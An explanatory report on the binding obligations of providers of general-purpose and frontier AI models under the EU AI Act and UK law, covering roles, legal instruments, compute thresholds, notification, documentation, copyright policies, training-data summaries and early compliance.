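# Binding obligations for general-purpose and frontier AI models in UK and EU law

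## What makes a duty on an AI model legally binding

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places duties directly on the companies that make these models and lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, fine them for breaches. The UK has no statute for such models. It relies on general law that existing regulators apply, on guidance, and on developers' cooperation. In October 2026, the UK government tabled an amendment to a cyber security bill that would give it a narrow power over AI agents.

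Whether a document legally binds a company depends on who made it and under what power. Its wording is a poor guide, because a voluntary code can contain firm commitments and a regulator's guidance can use the word "must" without itself creating a legal duty.

### Models, systems, providers and deployers

Suppose a furniture shop uses a chat assistant on its website to answer questions about deliveries. A developer trained the underlying language model. A software firm added a chat window and a link to the shop's order records, and it sells the finished assistant to retailers. Under the AI Act, the developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the software firm is the provider of an AI system (a "downstream provider", because it builds on a model), and the shop is a deployer. The customer who asks a question has no role under the Act, because the definition of a deployer excludes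 personal, non-professional use.

The legal definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, depend on what a company does. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing it on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether or not users pay. A company can therefore hold several roles at once. If the shop had commissioned the assistant and run it under its own brand, it would be both the system's provider and its user. A developer that sells its own chatbot is the provider of both the model and the system. Under *Recital 97* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, it has the duties on models as well as those on systems.

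Under the same recital, an AI model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. However, as JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* points out, the Act defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model", so readers have to infer the broader term's meaning from the recital. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) adds that much of the vocabulary dates from earlier kinds of software and fits large language models poorly, which matters because the Act gives model providers and system providers separate obligations.

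The European Commission's answers to common questions about the EU AI Act do not treat AI agents, meaning software that uses a model to carry out tasks with some independence, as a separate category. Because the Act does not define an agent, the Commission says only that one will "typically" contain a general-purpose model and, because it usually has an interface, also count as an AI system. In that case, the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply.

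UK law has no statutory equivalent of these roles. A developer's duties instead depend on which other legal categories it falls into, such as controller of personal data or trader selling to consumers.

### Legal instruments in order of force

Statutes rank highest among the sources of binding duties. In the UK, a statute is an Act of Parliament. The nearest EU equivalent is a regulation, which the European Parliament and the Council (the body of member state governments) adopt on a proposal from the Commission. Article 288 of the EU's governing treaty makes a regulation "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States" (EUR-Lex, *Consolidated Version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, 2012), so a company owes the duty from the date in the text, without any national parliament having to pass a law. A directive instead binds member states to a result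 and leaves them to write the national law that achieves it (EUR-Lex, *EU legal instruments*). The AI Act is a regulation, and it subjects model providers that ignore it to fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

UK ministers make secondary legislation under a power that an Act gives them, usually as a statutory instrument, which Parliament can reject but can hardly ever amend. In the EU, the Commission makes it, as delegated acts (which fill in or alter less essential parts of a law) or implementing acts (which set uniform conditions for applying it). According to EUR-Lex, a law that allows delegated acts must fix the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power, and it can never delegate the essential elements of a subject. The AI Act allows the Commission to change the computing threshold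 for its upper tier of models by delegated act. Under Article 97, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), such a change takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, and either can revoke the power.

Valid secondary legislation binds a company just as a statute does, but a power to make such legislation creates no duty until someone uses it. This matters for the UK's October 2026 amendment because secondary legislation and consultation with industry are still to follow, as Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported.

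An approved code is a document that a statute provides for and a public body endorses, but that is not itself law. Britain's Highway Code is a familiar example. Breaking one of its recommendations is not in itself an offence, but a court can take the breach into account when deciding who was to blame for a crash. Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. According to the law firm Arendt, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed on 1 August 2025 that the code is an adequate voluntary way to show compliance. A provider that ignores the code breaks no rule, but must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act.

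Guidance is a regulator's or government's published account of how it reads the law or what it expects. The Dutch central bank's table of EU acts (DNB, 2011) puts guidelines on the third and lowest level. The European Commission says that recommendations, a related category, suggest a line of action "without imposing any legal obligation". Ignoring guidance carries no penalty in itself, but it is risky, because the body that wrote the guidance often decides whom to investigate, and a company that prefers its own reading may end up defending it in court. Guidance can change the details of what companies do when a statute already imposes a duty, but without that duty the regulator has nothing to enforce.

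The last category is the voluntary commitment, which a company makes by itself or at a government's invitation. One example is the Commission's AI Pact, which invites companies to follow key parts of the AI Act. Much of the UK's access to unreleased models also depends on developers' consent. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has more than 100 technical specialists testing advanced systems, according to the AI minister's statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). But AISI is not a regulator and has no statutory powers over developers, so a developer that declines to cooperate risks bad publicity and a worse relationship with the government, but not a fine. A public promise can still have legal effects, for instance if it misleads consumers or forms part of a contract. Narayan concedes the limits of relying on goodwill, arguing that the government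 needs its own expertise because developers' assessments of their own systems are not enough.

### A four-part test

Rank alone does not settle how much a duty binds. A regulation can contain provisions too vague to break, or provisions that no authority can yet enforce. For a regulatory duty to bind in the full sense, it needs four things:

1. A defined addressee: the law identifies who owes the duty.
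2. A defined act: the law states what that person must do or must not do, clearly enough for someone else to tell whether it has happened.
3. A body with power to check: an authority can demand documents, test the model or inspect, whether or not the company agrees.
4. A consequence for breach: a fine, an order to change or withdraw a product, or some other penalty.

The AI Act's duties on models show why the last two conditions need separate attention. Since 2 August 2025, a provider placing a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to draw up technical documentation, so the duty had an addressee and a required act from that day. But under *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which sets the Act's starting dates, the article on fines for model providers and the chapter containing the Commission's powers to request documents and evaluate models were not among the provisions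 that started early. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* noted that penalties would be possible only from 2 August 2026. Providers therefore owed duties for a year that the Commission could not enforce, but those duties now meet all four conditions.

A duty can also become weaker under the second part of the test while remaining in a binding law. Article 4 of the AI Act used to oblige providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. In July 2026 Parliament and Council, citing the burden on smaller companies, changed this to a duty to take measures to support the development of that understanding. The duty still applies to providers and deployers, but it is now much harder to identify a company that has breached it.

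AISI's testing is also not legally binding, but for a different reason. The institute has the expertise to examine a model, though it has no power to demand access to one, and no law requires developers to provide it.

The test fits regulatory duties better than ordinary liability. If a defective product injures someone, a court may order the maker to pay heavy damages even if no inspector ever visited and no rule specified in advance what the maker should have done. Such liability can influence a developer's decisions, but it gives no authority a way to examine a model before harm occurs, and it depends on a claimant who can prove the case.

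### The layout of the AI Act

Most of the AI Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. The European Commission's overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The ninth ban, on "nudification" apps and other systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, has applied only since 2 December 2026.

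The next tier below the bans is high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets credit. Companies may sell these only after meeting requirements on risk assessment, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, among other things. Lighter transparency rules require chatbots to make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine, and require labels on AI-generated content in certain cases. The Act adds no rules for the many remaining systems, such as spam filters and AI in video games.

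The rules on general-purpose models are in a separate chapter, Chapter V, and apply to a model regardless of what anyone later builds with it. The furniture shop's assistant is not high-risk, but the developer of the model inside it has the same Chapter V duties as it would if the customer were a hospital. Every provider has duties on documentation and copyright, with some exceptions. Providers of models with systemic risk (the most capable tier, which the Act identifies partly by the computing power used in training) must also assess and reduce those risks.

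The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, was the first substantive amendment to the Act. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses but left the starting date for the duties on models unchanged. Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys, moved to 2 August 2028. Parliament and Council said they postponed these duties because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late, as were the national authorities that were supposed to supervise them. The duties on models were originally due to start twelve months before the earliest high-risk duties, and the gap is now twenty-eight months. The National Law Review warned companies against reading the Omnibus as a broad pause on AI regulation.

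### Timeline, March 2023 to December 2026

- 29 March 2023, UK: the government publishes its white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which leaves AI to existing regulators.
- November 2023, UK: the government launches the AI Safety Institute, which it renames the AI Security Institute in February 2025.
- 1 August 2024, EU: the AI Act enters into force.
- 2 February 2025, EU: the first eight bans begin to apply.
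- 10 July 2025, EU: the Commission publishes the code of practice for general-purpose models.
- 2 August 2025, EU: the duties on new general-purpose models begin to apply; models already on the market have until 2027.
- 12 November 2025, UK: the government introduces the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.
- 19 November 2025, EU: the Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus.
- 27 July 2026, EU: the Omnibus enters into force.
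- 2 August 2026, EU: the Commission gains its powers to check models and fine their providers.
- 12 October 2026, UK: Narayan tells Parliament that the government is considering how the bill could better protect essential services against emerging threats.
- 14 October 2026, EU: Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports on the first test of the new powers, which involves OpenAI and Anthropic.
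- 19 October 2026, UK: the government tables its amendment to the bill on AI cyber security incidents.
- 2 December 2026, EU: the ban on nudification apps begins to apply.
- 6 December 2026, EU: the Commission is still assessing the two companies' replies and could open formal investigations before the end of the month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

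## Which models the EU rules cover

A developer's duties under Chapter V of the AI Act depend on whether its model is general-purpose and, if so, whether it is also classed as having systemic risk. The Act defines both categories by what a model can do. Because capability is hard to measure, especially before training has finished, both assessments start in practice with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

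The Commission will normally treat a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros). This threshold comes from guidelines that do not bind providers, although the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times as much, is presumed to belong in the upper tier.

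### General-purpose models and the 10²³ line

Article 3 of the Act, as the European Commission reproduces it, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into many different products. It excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. The definition gives no figure, so a developer cannot tell from it how much generality counts as "significant".

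Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is probably general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. The Commission decided that a precise list of capabilities was not feasible because general-purpose models and their uses vary so much. It chose compute because this single number reflects both the size of a model and the amount of training data, and because providers can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission gave language a special place in the test because it considers that models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives them such a wide range of abilities.

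The test is only indicative, so a model's actual abilities can override it in either direction. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, because its task is too narrow, even if it generates text and was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. The Commission reaches the same conclusion for models that only compose music or only sharpen images. A model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it is exceptionally versatile for its size.

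The draft guidelines set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. The Commission raised it to 10²³ after deciding that several of its smaller reference models, which academic and non-profit groups had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

Among the eight reference models in the final version, compute also follows size only loosely. One has 3.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, which is below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developer used about eleven times as much text. The Act's preamble uses a different rule of thumb: a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general-purpose. The two tests can therefore classify some small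 models differently.

### The upper tier and the 10²⁵ line

Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, a general-purpose model enters the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The risks that justify the extra duties are specific to such capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

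The European Commission does not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of ability and expects the standard to rise as models improve. The law does, however, set a fixed compute threshold, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

A provider calculating cumulative compute must count the main training run, later fine-tuning, the training of any existing model it builds on, and the generation of private synthetic data. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety testing and failed experiments that contributed only lessons for its researchers.

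It can also leave out the training of a larger "parent" model in distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a bigger one. A small model can therefore stay below the threshold even if its parent is far above it, although any private training data the parent generated still counts. Providers may choose their own estimation method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

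### The arithmetic for three models

For many language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The formula uses six because, for each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to calculate how the parameters should change. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token.

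The table applies it to three invented models that generate text.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | Below both lines |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | General-purpose, lower tier |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | General-purpose, upper tier |

The one-billion-parameter model's training compute is about an eighth of the 10²³ FLOP threshold, so its developer probably has no obligations under Chapter V. The model would have been just over the lower threshold in the draft guidelines.

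The 70-billion-parameter model's training compute is 63 times the lower threshold but only 63% of the upper one. That could change after release, because the Commission treats everything the original provider does to a model after starting its large initial training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the provider trained the model on another 9 trillion tokens, its total compute would pass 10²⁵ FLOP and it would move into the higher tier.

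The 400-billion-parameter model is clearly in the upper tier. Its developer could check the estimate against hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. With the values the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100 chip (a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, half of it achieved), 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 10,000 chips about twelve weeks.

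### Notifying the Commission and contesting the classification

The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model has to report it. The European Commission's *Article 52* text requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after its model meets the condition for the upper tier or it becomes known that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total computation before the run starts and notify based on that estimate. The deadline can therefore pass while the model is still in training. Companies that were already training or planning such models for the EU market when the duties began on 2 August 2025 had two weeks from that date to notify.

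The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold, such as the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model, does not have to notify, but the Commission expects it to keep monitoring its compute in case the total later exceeds the threshold.

For now, compute is effectively the only trigger for notification, apart from certain modifications of models already in the upper tier. The Act lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators by delegated act, but until it does, a developer with a very capable model below 10²⁵ FLOP has no other numerical test to apply.

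A provider can use its notification to argue that, exceptionally, its model does not present systemic risks. Its best argument will often be that the model is not among the most advanced despite its training compute, perhaps because an inefficient training run gave disappointing results. The provider bears the burden of proof. It should submit benchmark scores, or forecasts if training is unfinished, and the Commission strongly advises it to add details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected tool use. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the case would be harder to make for a model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP than for one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵.

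A provider cannot take its model out of the upper tier by arguing that safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, eliminate systemic risk. The Commission will answer that the risk still exists and that the safeguards are part of managing it. The provider can count them towards its duty to reduce risk.

The extra duties still apply while the Commission considers a provider's argument. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

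This procedure should become more useful as the frontier advances. A model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP may have been among the most advanced when legislators chose the threshold, but it is easier to argue that the model no longer is once many others have used several times as much compute.

### Designation below the threshold

The European Commission can also put a model in the upper tier on its own initiative, whatever its compute. Its question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that some models below the threshold might still pose systemic risks, for example through their reach or through "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

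Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which SpringLex's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and training compute, for which the Commission may substitute estimates of cost, time or energy use. The other criteria are the types of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy and access to tools, its reach, and its number of registered end-users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it has been made available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The 70-billion-parameter model could therefore become an upper-tier model because of its popularity or its performance as an agent, without any further training.

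The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when the Commission announced the start of enforcement in July 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

The extra duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of the designation. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

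The Commission can also designate a model if its provider failed to give the required notification. In that case, the extra duties have applied since the model first met the condition, and the Commission can fine the provider for not notifying it.

### Whether the thresholds have changed

Neither threshold appears to have changed since the rules began to apply. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that month's amendments, still sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP. The other, 10²³ FLOP, has not changed since the Commission published the final guidelines.

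Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the upper threshold by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for instance if better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. The Commission can change the lower threshold more easily, by revising its own guidelines.

Pressure to raise the upper threshold began before the duties applied. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave lower priority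 to work on the systemic-risk criteria. By April, the Commission had still not committed to a new number, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

A higher threshold would remove the automatic presumption for some models but would not necessarily take them out of the upper tier. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, the 400-billion-parameter model would fall below it. The model would still belong in the upper tier if its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designated it.

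### Companies that modify another company's model

Many businesses fine-tune a model that somebody else trained, for example on their own legal documents or customer records. According to the Act's preamble, modifying a model can produce a new one, but the Act does not specify how much modification makes a company a provider. The European Commission considers a company a provider only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

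For the 400-billion-parameter model, the threshold is a third of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company would have to train all of the model's parameters on more than 5 trillion tokens to exceed it. Fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens, which is a lot of text for most businesses, would take about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or one five-thousandth of the threshold. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently qualify and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

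If a company does not know how much compute went into the original model and cannot estimate it, the Commission replaces the line with a third of the relevant general threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original is in the upper tier and about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it is not. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the substitute is 63 times lower than the ordinary line of 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies planning substantial modifications therefore have good reason to obtain or estimate the original figure.

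A company whose modification passes the threshold takes on duties only for that modification. It must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and summary of training data need cover only the data it added. If the original model is in the upper tier, however, the law presumes that the modified version is too, so the company must also notify the Commission and take on the extra safety duties.

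A company can also move a lower-tier model into the upper tier by training it further. If another developer trained the 70-billion-parameter model with an additional 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that developer would pass the one-third threshold and become a provider. The original training compute also counts, so the total would be 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the upper threshold.

### Companies outside the EU

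Article 2 of the Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether they are "established or located within the Union or in a third country" (text with the July 2026 amendments in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A London developer that sells customers in Paris access to its model has the same duties as a French competitor. It must also appoint a representative in the EU before it starts selling there, unless the exemption for certain open-source models applies.

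The rules can also apply to a developer that has no EU customers. For example, a Californian company might supply a model to a software firm in Brazil, which builds it into an app and sells the app in Spain. The European Commission considers the model to be on the EU market as soon as the app is, and treats the Californian company as the model's provider.

The Californian company can avoid this by excluding the model's distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including its use inside other companies' products. If the Brazilian firm sells the app in Spain anyway, it becomes the provider of the model and must provide documentation and a summary of the training data, even though it did not train the model.

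### How many models are in the upper tier

There is no reliable public count. Article 52 requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, subject to trade secret protection, but no official list appears to be available. The best substitutes come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of models worldwide.

For general-purpose models as a whole, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that used more than 10²³ FLOP, and another 126 that might have, when the guidelines appeared in July 2025. Probably far fewer have current duties in the EU, because some are not on sale there and older ones have until August 2027 to comply. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries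 assessed, 20 still missing* listed 39 published summaries of training data and estimated that 20 more models should have had one. That suggests a total of about 60 models across both tiers.

For the upper tier, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reported that Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP in May 2026. The figure is second-hand, and the site rated the evidence as weak. Bertuzzi had reported in April that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months, so the number has probably grown since May. The count is based only on compute, so it can include models that are not available in the EU and omit any that the Commission has designated below the threshold.

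The number of providers is just as uncertain. In August 2026, the AI Office sent requests for information about systemic risk to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language article *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026). The Commission did not publish the full list of recipients, and receiving a request does not prove that a company has a model in the upper tier.

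## What every provider of a general-purpose model must do in the EU

A developer of a general-purpose model has duties under Articles 53 and 54 of the AI Act even if the model is far below the upper tier. The developer must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

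| Duty | Who sees the result | Applies to open-source models below the upper tier? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| Information for system builders (Annex XII) | Companies that plan to build on the model | No |
| Copyright policy | Authorities, if they ask | Yes |
| Summary of training content | The public | Yes |
| Authorised representative | AI Office, which can deal with the representative directly | No |

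*Article 53*, as given on the European Commission's page, also requires providers to cooperate with the Commission and national authorities. The page shows no changes from the July 2026 amendments.

### Technical documentation

Annex XI sets the minimum content of the file for the authorities. A provider must describe the tasks the model is meant to perform, its architecture and number of parameters, its inputs and outputs, its licence and its acceptable-use policy. It must explain its training methods and main design choices, where the data came from, how it cleaned the data and how it looked for bias. It must also state the training compute, the training time and the energy used. If it has not measured the energy, it can estimate it from the compute. Article 53 also requires the file to cover the testing process and evaluation results.

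A provider must keep this file up to date but does not have to submit it when releasing a model. The provider has to hand it over only if the AI Office or a national authority asks for it, and they must keep it confidential. Regulators might therefore not read the documentation for a little-known model for years.

Annex XII covers the information the provider must give to companies that build on the model, such as the software firm behind the furniture shop's assistant. The firm needs to know how to connect the model to its own software, how much text the model can process at once, which uses the licence forbids and what kinds of data went into training. Annex XII leaves out compute, energy use and the reasoning behind design choices. The European Commission text requires the information to give system builders "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, but also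 protects the provider's trade secrets. It does not explain what happens when a builder needs a fact the provider regards as secret.

The transparency chapter of the code of practice combines both sets of information in one form, which shows whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or system builders. Companies that sign the chapter also promise to publish contact details for requests. They agree to answer system builders' requests for further information within 14 days in normal circumstances and to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release, although Article 53 sets neither period.

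### Copyright policy

EU copyright law lets people with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (analysis by computer), unless the rights holder has opted out. Article 53 requires every provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, in particular for finding and respecting these opt-outs.

The best-known opt-out is robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator states which crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) may visit. A newspaper can use it to block GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, while still allowing search engines. But the file covers a whole site or parts of it, and the newspaper controls it, so a photographer whose picture appears on the site can't use it to opt out.

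According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it is still unsettled which other signals count as machine-readable opt-outs and whether the policy must cover training outside the EU. The Act's preamble says the policy must cover such training if the provider sells the model in the EU, and the law firm Steptoe reads the duty the same way in *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024). However, a preamble only guides the reading of the articles and cannot create a duty by itself.

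The code's copyright chapter is more specific than the Act. Signatories promise to:

- put the policy in a single document and make named parts of the organisation responsible for it;
- respect paywalls and other technical barriers when crawling;
- exclude websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers;
- obey robots.txt and other widely adopted opt-out signals;
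- take technical steps to stop the model reproducing protected works, and forbid infringing uses in their terms;
- give rights holders a contact point for complaints.

The promise about outputs addresses a real legal risk. In November 2025, in a case between the German music rights society GEMA and OpenAI, a Munich court held that memorised song lyrics reproduced by a model were infringing copies.

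Neither the Act nor the code requires a provider to publish its policy, although the code encourages signatories to publish a summary. There also appears to be no systematic study of the policies, so outsiders must judge them mostly from what providers write about opt-outs in their training summaries.

The opt-out system may change. The Commission consulted on copyright and AI until 3 November 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). *Copyright & AI* (Wham, 2026), written for a technology industry group's policy project, urged the Commission to support international standards and avoid mandating opt-out mechanisms that do not work. Two weeks after the consultation closed, eleven member states called for new rules (Euronews, *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules*, 2026).

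### The public summary of training content

Providers must write this summary using the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published in July 2025. The template covers all data used in training, from the first run to fine-tuning, whether or not copyright protects it. It does not require providers to disclose documents that a finished model merely looks up to answer a question.

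The level of detail depends on where the data came from:

- **Overall size:** the provider ticks one of three ranges for each type of data. For text, these are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion.
- **Public datasets:** it names and links to each large one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data of that type.
- **Licensed data:** it states only whether it has licensing deals with rights holders, and for which types of data.
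- **Other private datasets:** it names the main ones only if their use is publicly known, and otherwise describes them in general terms.
- **Scraped websites:** it names its crawlers, gives the collection period and lists the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content.
- **User data and AI-generated data:** it states which of its services supplied user data and which models generated training material.

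The provider must also describe how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The domain list matters most to rights holders. A provider must list 10% of the domains it scraped, so a company that scraped 2 million would list 200,000. A small company must list 5% of domains or 1,000, whichever is lower, so with the same data it would list only 1,000. The requirement covers only websites that the provider scraped itself or had scraped on its behalf. A provider that took all its web text from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, could name the archive and list no domains. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of the 10% rule.

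The provider must publish the summary on its website by the day it releases the model in the EU, and alongside the model wherever it distributes the model publicly. If it keeps training the model on new data that would change the summary, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to publish, and can leave gaps if they explain why the information is missing or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve.

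OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows that a provider can complete the form and disclose little. OpenAI ticked the highest range for text, images, audio and video. It named one large public dataset, Common Crawl, without stating which of the archive's editions it used. In the field for domain names, it listed only types of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". It was more precise about opt-outs, naming its crawler, GPTBot, and stating that it designed GPTBot to obey robots.txt. It also said it used a US government list of piracy sites as one signal when excluding data.

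### The authorised representative

Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint its representative by written mandate. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties. It keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's release and gives the AI Office whatever it needs to verify compliance. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaching the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

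A large foreign developer can avoid the duty to appoint an EU representative by releasing its models through a European subsidiary. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra names OpenAI Ireland Ltd as the provider and marks the representative field "not applicable". Mätzler, whose own firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects companies without such a subsidiary to have a representative in place.

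### The open-source exemption

A provider of an open-source model below the upper tier does not have to prepare either set of documentation or appoint a representative. To qualify, it must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it. It must also publish the model's parameters, often called weights, and information about its architecture and use.

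A model that is free to download does not necessarily qualify for the open-source exemption. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that limit use to research or non-commercial purposes, or that require a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users. On that reading, Meta's Llama licences would not qualify, because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. A licence can still require users to credit the developer. The provider cannot charge for access to the model, but it can sell optional services around it.

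The exemption is based on the idea that anyone can examine an open model, so its provider needs to document less. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary because, according to the Act's preamble, published weights do not show which books or websites the developer used. Mistral AI, for example, releases many open models but says on its help page that it does not disclose its training datasets.

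Developers of open-source models in the upper tier have all the duties. According to the preamble, openness does not remove a systemic risk, and corrective measures may be harder to carry out after an open release, since the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. A model can lose the exemption after release. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model in the previous section released it openly and later trained it past 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer would have to prepare the documentation it had been allowed to skip.

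### How well providers have complied

Leading developers were slow to publish proper summaries. The digital policy group Open Future reports in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began and Google released Gemini 3 that November, both with only brief descriptions of their training data.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) carried out the first systematic study of these summaries, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. In January 2026 they searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft. They scored all five against 242 criteria, which measured transparency (whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people could find it, understand it and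 act on it). One researcher scored each document and another checked the scores.

Apertus, an open Swiss model, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 got 33% and 25%. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows the laws on personal information.

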